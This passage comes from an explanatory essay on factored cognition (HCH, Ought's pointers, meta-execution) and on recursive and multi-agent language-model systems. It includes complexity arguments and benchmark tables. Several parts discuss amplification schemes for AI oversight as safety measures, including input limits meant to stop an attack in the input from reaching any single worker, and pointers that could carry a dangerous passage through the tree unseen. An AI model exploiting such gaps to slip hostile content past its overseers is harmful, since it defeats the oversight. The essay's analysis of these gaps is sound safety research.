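Each step of the puzzle also has exactly one right answer, which makes votes easy to count. The workers do not have to find the strategy, and Meyerson and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of execution rather than insight. In a preliminary experiment, they also had models choose how to divide a problem, with votes on both the division and the answers. This system reached 95% accuracy at multiplying two six-digit numbers.

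### What parallel workers cannot shorten

MAKER solved the puzzle as a chain, but it does not require a chain. For a given number of disks, the binary digits of m determine the mth move, so a million workers who each knew only their own number could write out the whole solution in parallel.

Other tasks seem to allow no such shortcut. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) define a problem as parallel if circuits of simple logic gates can solve it with width polynomial in the input length N and depth at most some fixed power of log N. They call all other problems inherently serial. Their standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each gate is trivial to evaluate once its inputs are known, but nobody knows a general way to find the output without working through the circuit step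 by step.

Another example is Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. Each cell in the next row depends only on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours, so the rule has only eight cases. It can still carry out any computation, so predicting a cell many rows down is as hard to parallelise as the circuit value problem.

No one has proved that inherently serial problems of this kind exist. The evidence for them is that a parallel method for the circuit value problem would give one for every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, which most researchers think is impossible. The definition also concerns only the worst case, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most practical instances or give a good enough approximation. They argue that mathematical question answering is probably inherently serial because solutions resemble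 circuits. This is less convincing for school problems, because they have only a few steps and the definition concerns growth as inputs get longer.

Parallel workers who cannot communicate fail at much easier tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues consider two separate paths of length L, with the points listed in random order, and ask which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given starting point. In their simplified model, a reasoner looks up the neighbours of one point at a time. It can always answer correctly after L − 1 lookups (99 for a path of length 100), but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer (49 for the same path) it does exactly as well as a coin toss. In their tests on reasoning models, majority voting was ineffective when each chain of reasoning was too short.

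*L1* (2025), a paper on training models to control the length of their reasoning, reports that voting almost always does worse on mathematics problems than one longer chain with the same number of tokens. Voting still improved accuracy by more than ten per cent in some cases.

Parallel workers who can communicate do much better on the path problem. They can first find the point one step beyond each point, then combine those results to find the point two steps beyond, then four, and so on. Ten rounds of doubling cover 1,024 steps. The same method can shorten any chain with few possible notes. For each worker in the chain, the team lists every note she might receive and the note she would then pass on. It then merges the lists of adjacent workers in pairs, as the workers in state tracking did with their results, until one list describes the whole chain.

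These lists remain manageable if the notes grow no faster than log N, because the number of possible notes is then polynomial in N. If each worker's step is also a parallel problem, the whole task is parallel, even though the workers do it one after another. A note recording 1,000 cells of Rule 110 needs 1,000 bits, and no list could hold an entry for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible notes. A chain can therefore solve inherently serial problems only if its notes grow faster than log N. Small-input safety does not allow that unless workers can also pass on material they do not read.

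## Wide trees: each branch starts with a fresh context

A worker in a tree inherits no notes, unlike a worker in a chain. Ought calls this arrangement recursion and writes it f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n), where H is a short spell of human work and n is the maximum number of spells the whole tree may use on the task x.

### Questions go down, answers come back up

Ought's example is the question "What is 351 × 5019?" The first worker sees a workspace containing only that question. She might ask for 300 × 5019. A new worker receives that question in a separate workspace, and the reply, 1,505,700, appears under the original question. The first worker gets 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019 in the same way, adds the three replies and returns 1,761,669. The worker with 300 × 5019 may have asked someone else for 3 × 5019 and added two zeros, but the first worker sees only the result.

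Each workspace has a budget of calls. When a worker asks a sub-question, she sets the maximum number of calls her helper may use, and the reply includes the number actually used. If she has 20 calls, allows a helper 8 and learns that the helper used 3, she has 17 left. This caps the total work without anyone having to watch the whole tree. But the worker has to guess how hard each part is before anyone has tried it, and a helper who runs out of calls can return only a partial answer.

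Ought treats replies as instant. If waiting counted against a worker's fifteen minutes, the whole tree would have to finish within the fifteen minutes of the worker at the top. Pausing her clock while she waits would give her extra time to think, so Ought prefers to bring in a different person after each wait. It also considers having the worker write a simple program that combines the replies, so she doesn't have to return, but this restricts what she can do with the replies.

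### How far a tree can reach

Suppose each worker can read at most b items, where an item is either a piece of the original material or a helper's reply. One worker can cover b pieces. A worker who reads replies from b helpers can cover b², and each further level multiplies the coverage by b. A tree with d levels covers at most bᵈ pieces, so covering N pieces takes at least log N / log b levels. With b = 10, three levels can cover 1,000 pieces and six can cover a million.

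The value of b depends on message length. A worker who can read B bits can read at most B/m messages of m bits each. This example assumes that B is 26, the input size that Christiano felt fairly safe about, and ignores the bits the question needs. With one-bit messages, b is 26 and three levels cover 17,576 pieces. With ten-bit messages, b is 2 and covering 1,024 pieces takes ten levels. If messages are longer than 13 bits, a worker can read at most one, so the tree never covers more than one piece, however many levels it has.

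Covering a piece means only that information about it can reach the top. In the tree with one-bit items, the top worker receives 26 bits that depend on 17,576 pieces, which is enough for a count or a yes-or-no answer but little else.

Christiano's guess about general relativity was for a ten-level tree of 1.1 billion people, each with one day and ten questions. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic than he was. The time the tree would take depends on whether people can ask their questions all at once. If they can, the longest path runs through ten people and takes ten working days. If each question depends on the answer to the one before, only one person can work at a time, and the job takes 1.1 billion days, or about three million years. A research project would fall somewhere between, because some questions about gravity make sense only after others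 have answers.

### One process, three arrangements

A small example shows the trade-off between time, message length and total work. It has ten switches, each on or off, and a list of 1,024 instructions. Each instruction changes the switches in a way that depends on how all ten are set. The task is to find the final setting of the switches. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, so ten bits are enough to describe any of them.

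In a chain, each worker holds one instruction. She receives a note with the current setting, applies her instruction and passes on a note with the new setting. Each note is ten bits long, and the job takes 1,024 steps.

If a manager in a tree gives the first 512 instructions to one helper and the last 512 to another, the second helper needs to know the setting at the end of the first half. If she waits for it, and every helper further down does the same, the helpers still carry out all 1,024 instructions one after another, even though the tree has ten levels. The tree saves time only if the second helper can start without knowing that setting.

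One way is to guess the midpoint, a method that the computer scientist Walter Savitch published in 1970 to save memory. The manager asks whether the list leads from the starting setting to a proposed final setting. For each of the 1,024 possible midpoints, she asks one helper whether the first half of the list leads from the start to that midpoint, and another whether the second half leads from there to the end. If both say yes for at least one midpoint, the answer is yes. She can ask all 2,048 questions at once, and each helper splits her half the same way. After ten halvings, each helper has one instruction, which she can check directly.

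This takes only ten rounds of questions, but the bottom level has 2,048¹⁰ = 2¹¹⁰ calls, or about 1.3 × 10³³. A billion workers who each answered a billion questions a second would need about 41 million years, and they would have tested only one proposed final setting out of 1,024. Each question takes only 31 bits (20 for the two settings and 11 for the relevant part of the list), and each reply takes one. But each manager receives 2,048 replies. If nobody may read that many, further workers must combine them in pairs, which adds 11 rounds at every level.

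The other way is to prepare for every possible midpoint by merging tables in pairs, the same method that can shorten a chain with few possible notes. Each worker at the bottom writes a table showing what her instruction does to each of the 1,024 settings. At ten bits an entry, the table takes 10,240 bits. After ten rounds of merging, one table covers the whole list of instructions, and the manager looks up the starting setting in it. The tree needs only 2,047 workers, but each one above the bottom reads 20,480 bits, nearly 800 times the 26-bit limit.

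| Arrangement | Rounds | Longest message | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1,024 | 10 bits | 1,024 |
| Tree that guesses midpoints | 10 | 31 bits | about 2¹¹⁰ |
| Tree that returns tables | 10 | 10,240 bits | 2,047 |

Reducing depth therefore requires either longer messages or more work, though a smaller reduction adds less work. The manager could split the list only once and have one team run the first half while 1,024 other teams run the second half, each from a different possible midpoint. This roughly halves the time but takes about 525,000 steps in total instead of 1,024. The manager needs only one of the 1,024 results, but if she has to read them all to find it, she is again reading a 10,240-bit table.

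The tables grow steeply with the size of the state. With 20 switches instead of ten, each table would take about 21 million bits. Parity has a one-bit state, so its table has two one-bit entries, and a tree can compute it quickly with very short messages.

Most of the 2¹¹⁰ calls are repeats, because there are only about 2.1 billion different questions, one for each combination of a part of the list, a starting setting and a final setting. Saving replies in a shared store, which Ought calls caching, would remove almost all the work. The store also links branches that otherwise have no contact, so one wrong entry can mislead workers all over the tree.

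### Deep trees can do without long notes

In the previous section's Rule 110 example, each cell depends on three cells in the row above, so a chain has to carry a whole row of cells in its notes. A tree can work backwards instead. To find one cell in row 1,000, a worker asks for the three cells above it and applies the eight-case rule to the replies. Her question names a row and a position, which takes about 21 bits, and the three replies take one bit each. Everything she reads fits within 26 bits, as long as the workers at the bottom can look up single cells in the starting row.

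The tree reduces the amount of reading but not the time taken. It is 1,000 levels deep and makes about 3¹⁰⁰⁰ calls without caching, a 478-digit number. Caching reduces this to about a million distinct questions.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove a general result of this kind for language models. Their model writes a sub-question, a copy of the model answers it in an empty context, and only the answer joins the original text. If each context can hold S tokens, and S is at least the length of the input, the model can solve any problem that a computer can solve in 2^O(S) steps, which is exponential in S. A model that writes all its reasoning into one context would need an exponentially larger context to solve the same problems.

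The proof may need exponentially many levels, and the three researchers note that repeated calls can increase the total work unless the system stores replies. For a given context length and a fixed number of levels, recursion is no more powerful than one model that periodically summarises its own work. The result also assumes that each worker can read the whole input, so it shows how little working memory a worker needs but does not make a long input safe to read.

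### What a fresh context gains

Language models often use a long text less well than a short one, which is a practical reason to keep contexts short. Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models in *Context Rot* (2025), a report for Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications. They kept the question and the sentence containing the answer fixed, and added unrelated text around them. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the question and the answer had less wording and meaning in common. Adding a sentence similar to the right one also lowered accuracy, such as advice from a college professor when the question was about advice from a college classmate, and adding four such sentences lowered it further.

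A long context can lower a model's accuracy even when the model finds the right passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked models to recite the relevant text as well as solve the problem. With multiple-choice questions padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited the evidence word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Accuracy fell even when the added text was only blank spaces.

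These losses varied widely between models. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o still got every sum of three variables right but lost 7 points on school mathematics. Gemini gained 6 points on the same mathematics problems, while Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on multiple-choice questions. These are all old models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models, including more recent ones, on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek V3.1, the best at the longer length, dropped from 95.5% to 90.5%. The paper records one model that does not degrade, although it states that every model does. Long contexts are thus a common but not universal weakness, and later models may have less of it.

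*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* proves that a team of weaker models working on chunks of a text will beat one strong model reading all of it, once the text is long enough. The proof assumes that the strong model's losses grow faster than in proportion to the text's length and that the team's losses per chunk stay bounded, so it doesn't apply to a strong model whose losses grow slowly. In the paper's tests, weaker models working on chunks often did better than GPT-4o reading everything at once.

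A fresh context can also change what a model learns. Yang and colleagues trained three small models from scratch on the same search records to judge Go positions on a four-by-four board. One had the full record at every step, another could erase and summarise earlier work, and the third, a recursive model, had only the branch it was working on. The models then had to reproduce searches that were not in the training data.

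| What the model sees | Searches of familiar length | Longer searches than in training |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Record with summaries | 71.0% | 5.6% |
| Current branch only | 91.8% | 38.5% |

On searches of familiar length, all three models named the correct winner more than 96% of the time, but often without a valid argument. When Yang and colleagues counted only answers backed by a legal and consistent search, the recursive model scored 96.9% and the model with the full record scored 81.6%.

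In a later paper, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to shortcuts. Suppose that in every training example, the answer to some inner sub-question equals the final answer. A model that sees the full record can learn to copy that number, and then fails on problems where the two differ. A worker that never sees the inner sub-question can't learn this shortcut. With enough data, the model that saw everything did as well as the one that didn't on problems like those in training. It was also capable of representing the correct rule, but it failed on longer problems because the shortcut was simpler to learn.

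In practice, a fresh context often contains more than the sub-question. In another test, Yang and colleagues trained a model to solve logic puzzles by trying one assumption at a time, and gave every worker the original puzzle as well as its own part. The model scored 98% on easy puzzles and 64% on puzzles harder than any in its training, where guessing would score 50%. This design keeps each worker's reasoning short, but any attack in the original puzzle would reach every worker.

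### Lead agents and their helpers

Trees of language models are now common. In an early example from 2021, OpenAI had a model summarise sections of a book, then summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a tree in which the top model, called the lead agent, decides how to split the work. The lead agent receives a user's question, writes a plan and typically starts three to five helpers at once. Each helper has its own context and search tools, researches one aspect of the question, and returns its findings. The lead agent then decides whether to start more helpers. When it has enough information, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

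The system, with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research questions. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The system divided the companies among its helpers and found the names, while the single agent ran slow searches one at a time and failed. Running helpers and searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

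The multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent (about fifteen times as many as an ordinary chat, versus about four). On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from the extra tokens. Measuring how much the tree itself contributes would require comparing the two systems with the same number of tokens.

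*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that allows more levels. It stores the user's text outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The top model receives only basic facts about the text, such as its length and opening words, and writes code that cuts it up and sends pieces to other models. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5 at the top and the cheaper GPT-5-mini below. The tasks included questions about large codebases, research questions to be answered from 1,000 documents, counts that depend on nearly every line of a text, and questions that require comparing nearly every pair of entries.

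| System | Code | 1,000 documents | Every line | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 given the text directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Text outside the model, no helpers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of helpers | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The 1,000 documents were far too long for GPT-5 to read at once, so almost all of the improvement there came from keeping the text outside the model, and helpers added only a few points. Helpers made a clear difference when the answer depended on every line, and each extra level improved the score on pairs, though that last result rests on only 20 questions. But with Qwen3-Coder, an open model, at the top, the score on code fell from 66 to 56 when helpers became available.

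### When the pieces interact

A tree works best when each piece can be understood separately. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* gives the simple exception of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one worker has 2 and 9 and another has 4 and 5. If each returns the second-smallest number in its own part, the manager receives 9 and 5, but the right answer is 4. The paper adds a planner that rewrites the instructions so that each worker returns its two smallest numbers.

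The same approach can require long replies for the median, because a worker may need to return most of her numbers. As with the switches, a manager can keep the replies short by using more rounds of questions. If every number is below 1,024, she can ask the workers how many of their numbers are below 512, use the total to choose the next threshold, and find the median in ten rounds.

Both solutions require someone to know in advance how the pieces interact. If a clue in chapter four of a novel matters only because of a remark in chapter twelve, neither chapter's reader has a reason to mention it. The manager could give every pair of sections to a separate worker. For thirty sections of twenty pages, that means 435 workers reading 17,400 pages in total, instead of 30 reading 600. Checking every set of three would take 4,060 workers and about 244,000 pages.

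Fresh contexts also lead workers to repeat each other's work. A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* pointed out that the tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times, because the lemma is useful in many branches and no branch can see the others. Anthropic considers its system a poor fit for tasks, such as most programming, in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another.

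### When the first split is wrong

A mistake at the top of a tree affects everything below it, while a mistake at the bottom affects only one piece. Suppose the manager asks thirty helpers what their pages show about the character's reasons for leaving her family. A helper whose pages describe only the husband's debts may truthfully answer "nothing", although the debts are why the character left. Every helper has done her job, but the manager worded the question badly. Ought observes that a worker can reduce her responsibility by doing very little herself and delegating the rest, but she still has to delegate well.

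Anthropic had this problem in early versions of its system. When the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one helper investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both researched supply chains in 2025. The lead agent also sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question. Anthropic told the lead agent to give each helper a goal, a format for the answer, advice on sources and clear limits. It also told the lead agent to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

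The lead agent waits for each group of helpers to finish, so it cannot correct a bad instruction while they work. A single slow helper also delays the whole system. If each of ten helpers has a one-in-twenty chance of being slow, at least one will be slow in about 40% of rounds.

Ought proposes keeping every workspace open after its worker has replied. Later workers could then improve a question or an answer, and the system would mark any workspace that depends on it as out of date. This would allow early mistakes to be corrected, but the corrections could take a lot of work. In Christiano's ten-level tree, changing one of the ten questions that the top worker asks could require new work from 111 million people.

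### When the manager has too much to read

Dividing a long text among many workers produces many reports. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues note that designs with many workers and one manager only move the problem of long contexts to the manager, which has to read those reports. If the manager can read 200,000 tokens and each report takes 2,000, it can handle at most 100 workers. It may lose accuracy even before reaching that limit, as the reports fill its context.

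Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest adding intermediate managers who each combine a few reports, as in the tree that did best in their parity tests. With 100 reports per manager, two levels of managers can serve 10,000 workers. But the middle managers must condense the workers' 20 million tokens to 200,000, or 1%, for the top manager. Each extra layer can lose more detail. If each layer keeps 90% of the details that matter, 73% survive three layers and 35% survive ten. A wide tree has fewer layers but gives each manager more to read.

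Zhang and colleagues' system avoids some of this reading. The top model can leave its helpers' replies in variables and write code that counts, sorts or joins them, so it doesn't have to load them all into its own context. This works when a fixed rule can combine the replies. Code can count how many of thirty helpers mention money, but deciding whether the character left because of money requires reading what the helpers found.

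## Passing on what has not been read: pointers and lasting workers

The top model in Zhang and colleagues' system can leave a helper's reply in a variable and send that reply to another helper without reading it. The variable is a pointer, a reference to data or to another worker that a worker can pass on without reading what it refers to. Without pointers, a worker can pass on only what she has read or written. Ought observes that a system without pointers could not start to sort a list of a million items, because nobody could give the list to the first worker.

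### Lists and books that nobody reads whole

Ought marks pointers with square brackets. A worker who asks for [300] × [5019] sends her helper a question with two pointers in place of the numbers. The helper can open them or pass them unopened to her own helper.

To sort the million items, the first worker receives the request "sort #1". She opens #1 and sees "the list with first half #2 and second half #3". She asks one helper to sort #2 and another to sort #3, and gets back two new pointers, #4 and #5. A third helper merges the sorted halves by comparing the first item of each, taking the smaller, and asking someone else to merge what remains. Nobody opens more than two items. The whole sort takes at most about 19 million comparisons, but this way of merging is serial, so nearly two million of them may have to happen one after another.

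Ought's other example is a book stored as a linked list. A worker who opens the book sees the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Opening that pointer shows the next few sentences and another pointer. This keeps each portion small, but a worker must open every earlier portion to reach the last one. A table of contents made of pointers would let her reach it in a few steps.

### More routes, no more reading

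In the chain that read about the ball, the notes needed one bit for each person in town. With pointers, the notes need only contain "the guest list is #1". If the list is divided into halves, quarters and so on, a later worker can find one name among 1,024 in ten steps and open a single one-bit entry. The first worker still passes all 1,024 bits to the later one, as the proof requires, but nobody has to read them all.

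Finding out whether anybody attended both balls took 40 passes with 26-bit notes. With pointers, workers can halve the two lists ten times, until each of 1,024 workers has one person's entry from each list. Each worker opens her two bits and answers yes or no, and ten rounds of combining their answers give the result.

Pointers also help with the ten switches and 1,024 instructions. The tree that returned tables finished in ten rounds, but each manager had to read 20,480 bits. Each table can instead be stored as a set of branches, with one choice for each switch and a ten-bit entry at the end of every path. To merge two tables, a worker opens one entry in the first, follows the matching branches in the second, and returns a pointer to the entry she finds there. Other workers do the same for the other entries, so nobody reads more than ten bits of any table. The job then takes roughly 330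 steps, fewer than the chain's 1,024, but it takes roughly 15 million operations, while the chain takes only 1,024.

Low-bandwidth overseers need pointers. If they may see only 10⁸ different inputs, and a message can't refer to anything outside itself, then the original question must also be one of those 10⁸ inputs. Even an infinite tree could therefore answer only 10⁸ different questions, too few to include questions about arbitrary novels.

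The system has to assign pointers neutral labels such as #1 and #2, because a worker who could choose a label could hide information in it. Workers can also pass a pointer along any number of times before someone opens it, so a dangerous passage may reach a distant part of the tree without anyone on the way having seen it.

### Data that cannot change

Suppose two helpers hold pointers to the same chapter, and one deletes a page about the husband's debts because it is irrelevant to her question. The other then reports truthfully that the chapter never mentions debts. Neither helper assigned the other's task, and the deletion never passed through the manager who asked them both.

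Ought therefore wanted data that nobody can change. A worker who wants to edit the chapter creates a new version and returns a pointer to it, while existing pointers still lead to the old one. The new version can share its unchanged parts with the old. For example, replacing one item in a balanced tree of a million takes only about 20 new messages.

This preserves the simple duty of a worker in a tree, who can affect the rest of the tree only through her reply and the questions she asks her helpers. Christiano thought that if workers could change shared data, they would need additional rules about when to do so. Those rules differ from one program to another, and workers would need to understand them from the start.

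The outside world, however, can change. Ought would treat a search of Wikipedia as a lookup in fixed data, since articles change slowly compared with the time a task takes. But in a conversation with a user, each message changes the situation. One proposal is a pointer that nobody can copy, so that only one worker can talk to the user at a time. A worker who hands the pointer to a helper loses it, and sending a message uses it up and returns a new one with the reply. Another proposal is to restart the whole computation after every message, with a pointer to everything the user has said so far.

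### Workers who can be consulted again

In weak HCH, a helper answers one question and cannot be consulted again, so a follow-up goes to a new helper who knows nothing about the first question. In strong HCH, workers can consult the same helper again, and their messages may contain pointers to data or to other workers.

Ought treats workers as unchangeable too. A manager gets a pointer, @1, to a helper who has seen nothing. She asks @1 about chapter four and gets back an answer and a second pointer, @2, to the helper as she is after answering. The manager can ask @2 who the stranger at the door was. She can also return to @2 later with a different follow-up, and the helper will not remember answering the first one. Messages can include pointers, so the manager could also send @2 to the helper with chapter twelve and let the two helpers communicate directly.

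Nobody can save and return to a person's state of mind the way they can store and copy a language model's text, so with human workers, Ought would again bring in a new person for each message and show them only the saved workspace.

One reader of Christiano's proposal worried that follow-up questions might make decomposition unnecessary. After some training, the model is more capable than the human who manages it, so the human could keep asking the same copy to make a little more progress instead of dividing the problem. A helper who receives 100 messages can pursue one line of thought for as long as a chain of 100 workers could. The tree then contains a worker that thinks serially for a long time, and the scheme becomes one in which a model with plenty of time supervises the training of the next model. The reader thought this might work but would no longer be factored cognition. One could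 tell the human not to do this, but the system would lose some capability.

Follow-up messages also weaken the limit on inputs. A helper who receives 26 bits in each of 100 messages has received 2,600 bits, so an attack could be split across messages. The limit therefore has to cover everything a worker remembers. Ought proposes to show each worker only a fixed, finite amount of the workspace, which would enforce such a limit for human workers if a new person handled every message. A language model that keeps its whole conversation in context lacks this protection.

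### From letters to meaning

In the designs described so far, workers read the questions they answer. Meta-execution, another of Christiano's proposals, puts the question behind a pointer too. Instead of showing a question to one worker, the system asks a group of workers what someone who received the input #1 should do, where #1 points to the question. Each worker opens only a small part of #1.

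Ought's version represents the request "Read this book" as a pointer, #1. Opening #1 gives "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". Opening #2 gives "the word that starts with letter #4 and continues with letters #5", and opening #4 gives "R". The descriptions are wordy, but they follow a few fixed patterns, so each contains very little information.

Ought's example stops at the letters. To get from letters to words, the group could use a dictionary that branches on each letter. One worker opens "R", chooses the R branch, and passes that branch and the remaining letters to the next worker. After four letters, the group has a pointer to the entry for "read", though nobody has seen more than one letter of it. The same procedure finds "this" and "book".

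"Read" could be a command or a past-tense verb, and "book" could be a noun meaning a volume or a verb meaning to reserve. One worker sees only the grammatical possibilities, with the words themselves still behind pointers. She can work out that the first word is probably a command and the last a noun, so she returns "a command to do #8 to #9". Another worker opens part of the definition behind #8 and learns that it means going through a text. A third checks that #9 is a text the system has. The group can then decide to give #9 to a helper and ask for a report.

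The system also breaks the group's decision into small steps. Christiano suggests asking for the first character of the output and then the rest. If a single character is still too much, workers can ask for its code number, whether that number is zero, and whether it is odd or even, until every reply is yes or no.

All this takes many more steps than reading a sentence. The request has 12 letters, but a 600-page novel has around a million. Saving replies helps, because a worker who has not opened a pointer must act the same way whatever is behind it, so her reply can be reused in every such case. Another drawback is that a dictionary may leave out what the French translator knew. But reading in pieces might prevent any worker from seeing the whole of an attack in the input.

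### What the two kinds of HCH can compute

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger worked out which problems these schemes could solve in principle. He modeled the human as a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. He also assumed perfect training, meaning that the model answers every question exactly as the human would with the model's help. A scheme reaches a class of problems if, for each problem in the class, the human has a strategy that makes every perfectly trained model answer correctly.

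In the proofs, the workers imitate a Turing machine, a simple computer that moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols. In Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH, each worker makes one move and writes out the entire tape in her question to the next worker. Questions can have only polynomial length, so this method handles only PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

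With help from Sam Eisenstat, he soon improved the result by not writing out the tape. To find the machine's state and the symbol it is reading after i moves, a worker asks for the state and symbol after i − 1 moves, and for the symbols in the cells on either side, then applies the machine's rules to the replies. Other workers answer questions about more distant cells in the same way. The tree for Rule 110 also worked backwards like this from one cell. A number as large as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has only about 1,000 binary digits, so short questions can refer to exponentially many moves. Weak HCH therefore reaches EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

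Strong HCH reaches R, the class of decidable problems, which are the yes-or-no problems that some program always answers correctly given enough time and memory. It does this by simulating a Turing machine whose tape is stored as two linked lists, one on each side of the machine's current position. A worker sees the state, the current symbol and a pointer to each list. She makes one move and passes on the new state and pointers. She never opens more than the next cell, so the tape can be any length.

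| What a worker passes on | Shape | Class reached |
|---|---|---|
| The whole tape, as text | Chain | PSPACE |
| The number of a move and a cell | Deep tree | EXP |
| Pointers to the tape | Chain | R |

Pointers thus remove the limit that short notes place on a chain. Without them, a fixed input limit is much more restrictive than the class EXP suggests. For example, a 26-bit question that uses 13 bits to specify a move and 13 to specify a cell can cover only about 8,000 moves of a machine's run.

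Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so the schemes may be able to do more. Yang and colleagues later proved an upper bound for a wide family of systems in which models, tools and ordinary code call one another. If the models and tools are not too powerful themselves, such a system can solve only problems solvable in time exponential in the amount each call may store, however elaborate the code. Strong HCH is outside this family because a pointer can lead to any amount of stored material without adding to what the worker holds.

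Perfect training is a much stronger assumption than it may appear. One reader objected that a perfectly trained model would have to solve problems outside P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and that no physical machine can do this in practice. The existing safety arguments for these schemes describe what a perfectly trained model would do, so they may not apply to any model that people can build. Hubinger broadly agreed. He did not think the objection was necessarily bad news for the schemes, but it meant that someone had to find guarantees that hold for imperfect training.

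Another reader valued the results as a check, just as engineers might trust a learning method more if someone proved that it works under ideal conditions. He found these proofs less convincing than the corresponding proof for debate, a scheme in which two models argue before a human judge, because he did not expect real systems to work by imitating Turing machines. A person also differs from a polynomial-time algorithm, since nobody can multiply a trillion numbers together by hand, although the problem is in P. Yudkowsky's objection also applies to these proofs, because workers who each make one move of a machine need not understand the problem.

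### Recursive Language Models

Recursive Language Models, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, uses pointers. The top model writes code to examine a text stored in a variable, then receives only the length and a short extract of whatever the code prints. The code can call helpers inside a loop, so a few lines can start a separate call for every pair of entries in a list. A model that had to write out each request itself could delegate only a few. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than anything the model could write in one go.

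With one level of helpers, the code pastes a piece of text into each helper's context, so the helper reads it directly. With more levels, a helper can receive its piece as a variable in its own environment and divide it again. The system therefore has pointers to data, but it has no lasting workers, because each helper answers once and keeps no memory of earlier calls. It also does not try to keep inputs small. The top model is told that a helper can take about 500,000 characters and not to be afraid to use that capacity.

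Zhang and colleagues compared the system with other ways of handling long texts, on the same four kinds of task as before. One was a chain that summarises what it has read whenever its context fills up. Another was OpenCode, a coding agent, which they tested with the text in its context and with the text in a file. All the systems used GPT-5, though the chain used the much smaller GPT-5-nano for its summaries to save money.

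| System | Code | 1,000 documents | Every line | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Text in context, with helpers | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| OpenCode, text in context | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive Language Model, one level | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

A file also serves as a pointer. With the text moved into a file, OpenCode did slightly better than the recursive system on code and documents. Helpers did little for a model that had the whole text in its context. The recursive system was far ahead only on pairs. On the 1,000 documents, it cost an average of $0.99 per question, while having GPT-5-mini read everything would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. A few runs in which the system struggled cost much more than the rest.

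The system also improved reasoning on shorter problems made of many dependent parts, though much depended on the first split, as in other trees. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems alone, 50.6% with the recursive system, and 65.6% when the instructions also explained how to divide them. Without that explanation, its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%.

Models that were weaker at programming gained less. Qwen3-Coder's score on tasks that use every line fell from 48 with one level of helpers to 26 with two, although its score on the documents rose from 44.7 to 68. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to its frequent syntax errors, since each added level gives it more chances to make them. They also had to warn it against excessive delegation, because it otherwise made thousands of calls for basic tasks. Training can help, as fine-tuning the small model Qwen3-8B on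 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks improved its performance by a median of 28.3% across the four tasks.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the tests with other open models, using 20 questions and one run for each condition.

| Model and task | No recursion | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, finding one item | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, finding one item | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
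| DeepSeek v3.2, every line | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, every line | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

The one large gain is doubtful. Wang reports that DeepSeek had found the answers without recursion but scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. The drops from one level of recursion to two on the every-line task are less than two questions out of 20. The extra time is harder to dismiss, since DeepSeek's average for finding one item rose from 3.6 seconds without recursion to 89.3 with one level and 344.5 with two.

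A worker that holds only a pointer to a text can answer without opening it, and DeepSeek apparently did so in one of the failures. When Wang asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text, DeepSeek with two levels replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which the model had learned in training.

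## Messages between workers: what a network adds

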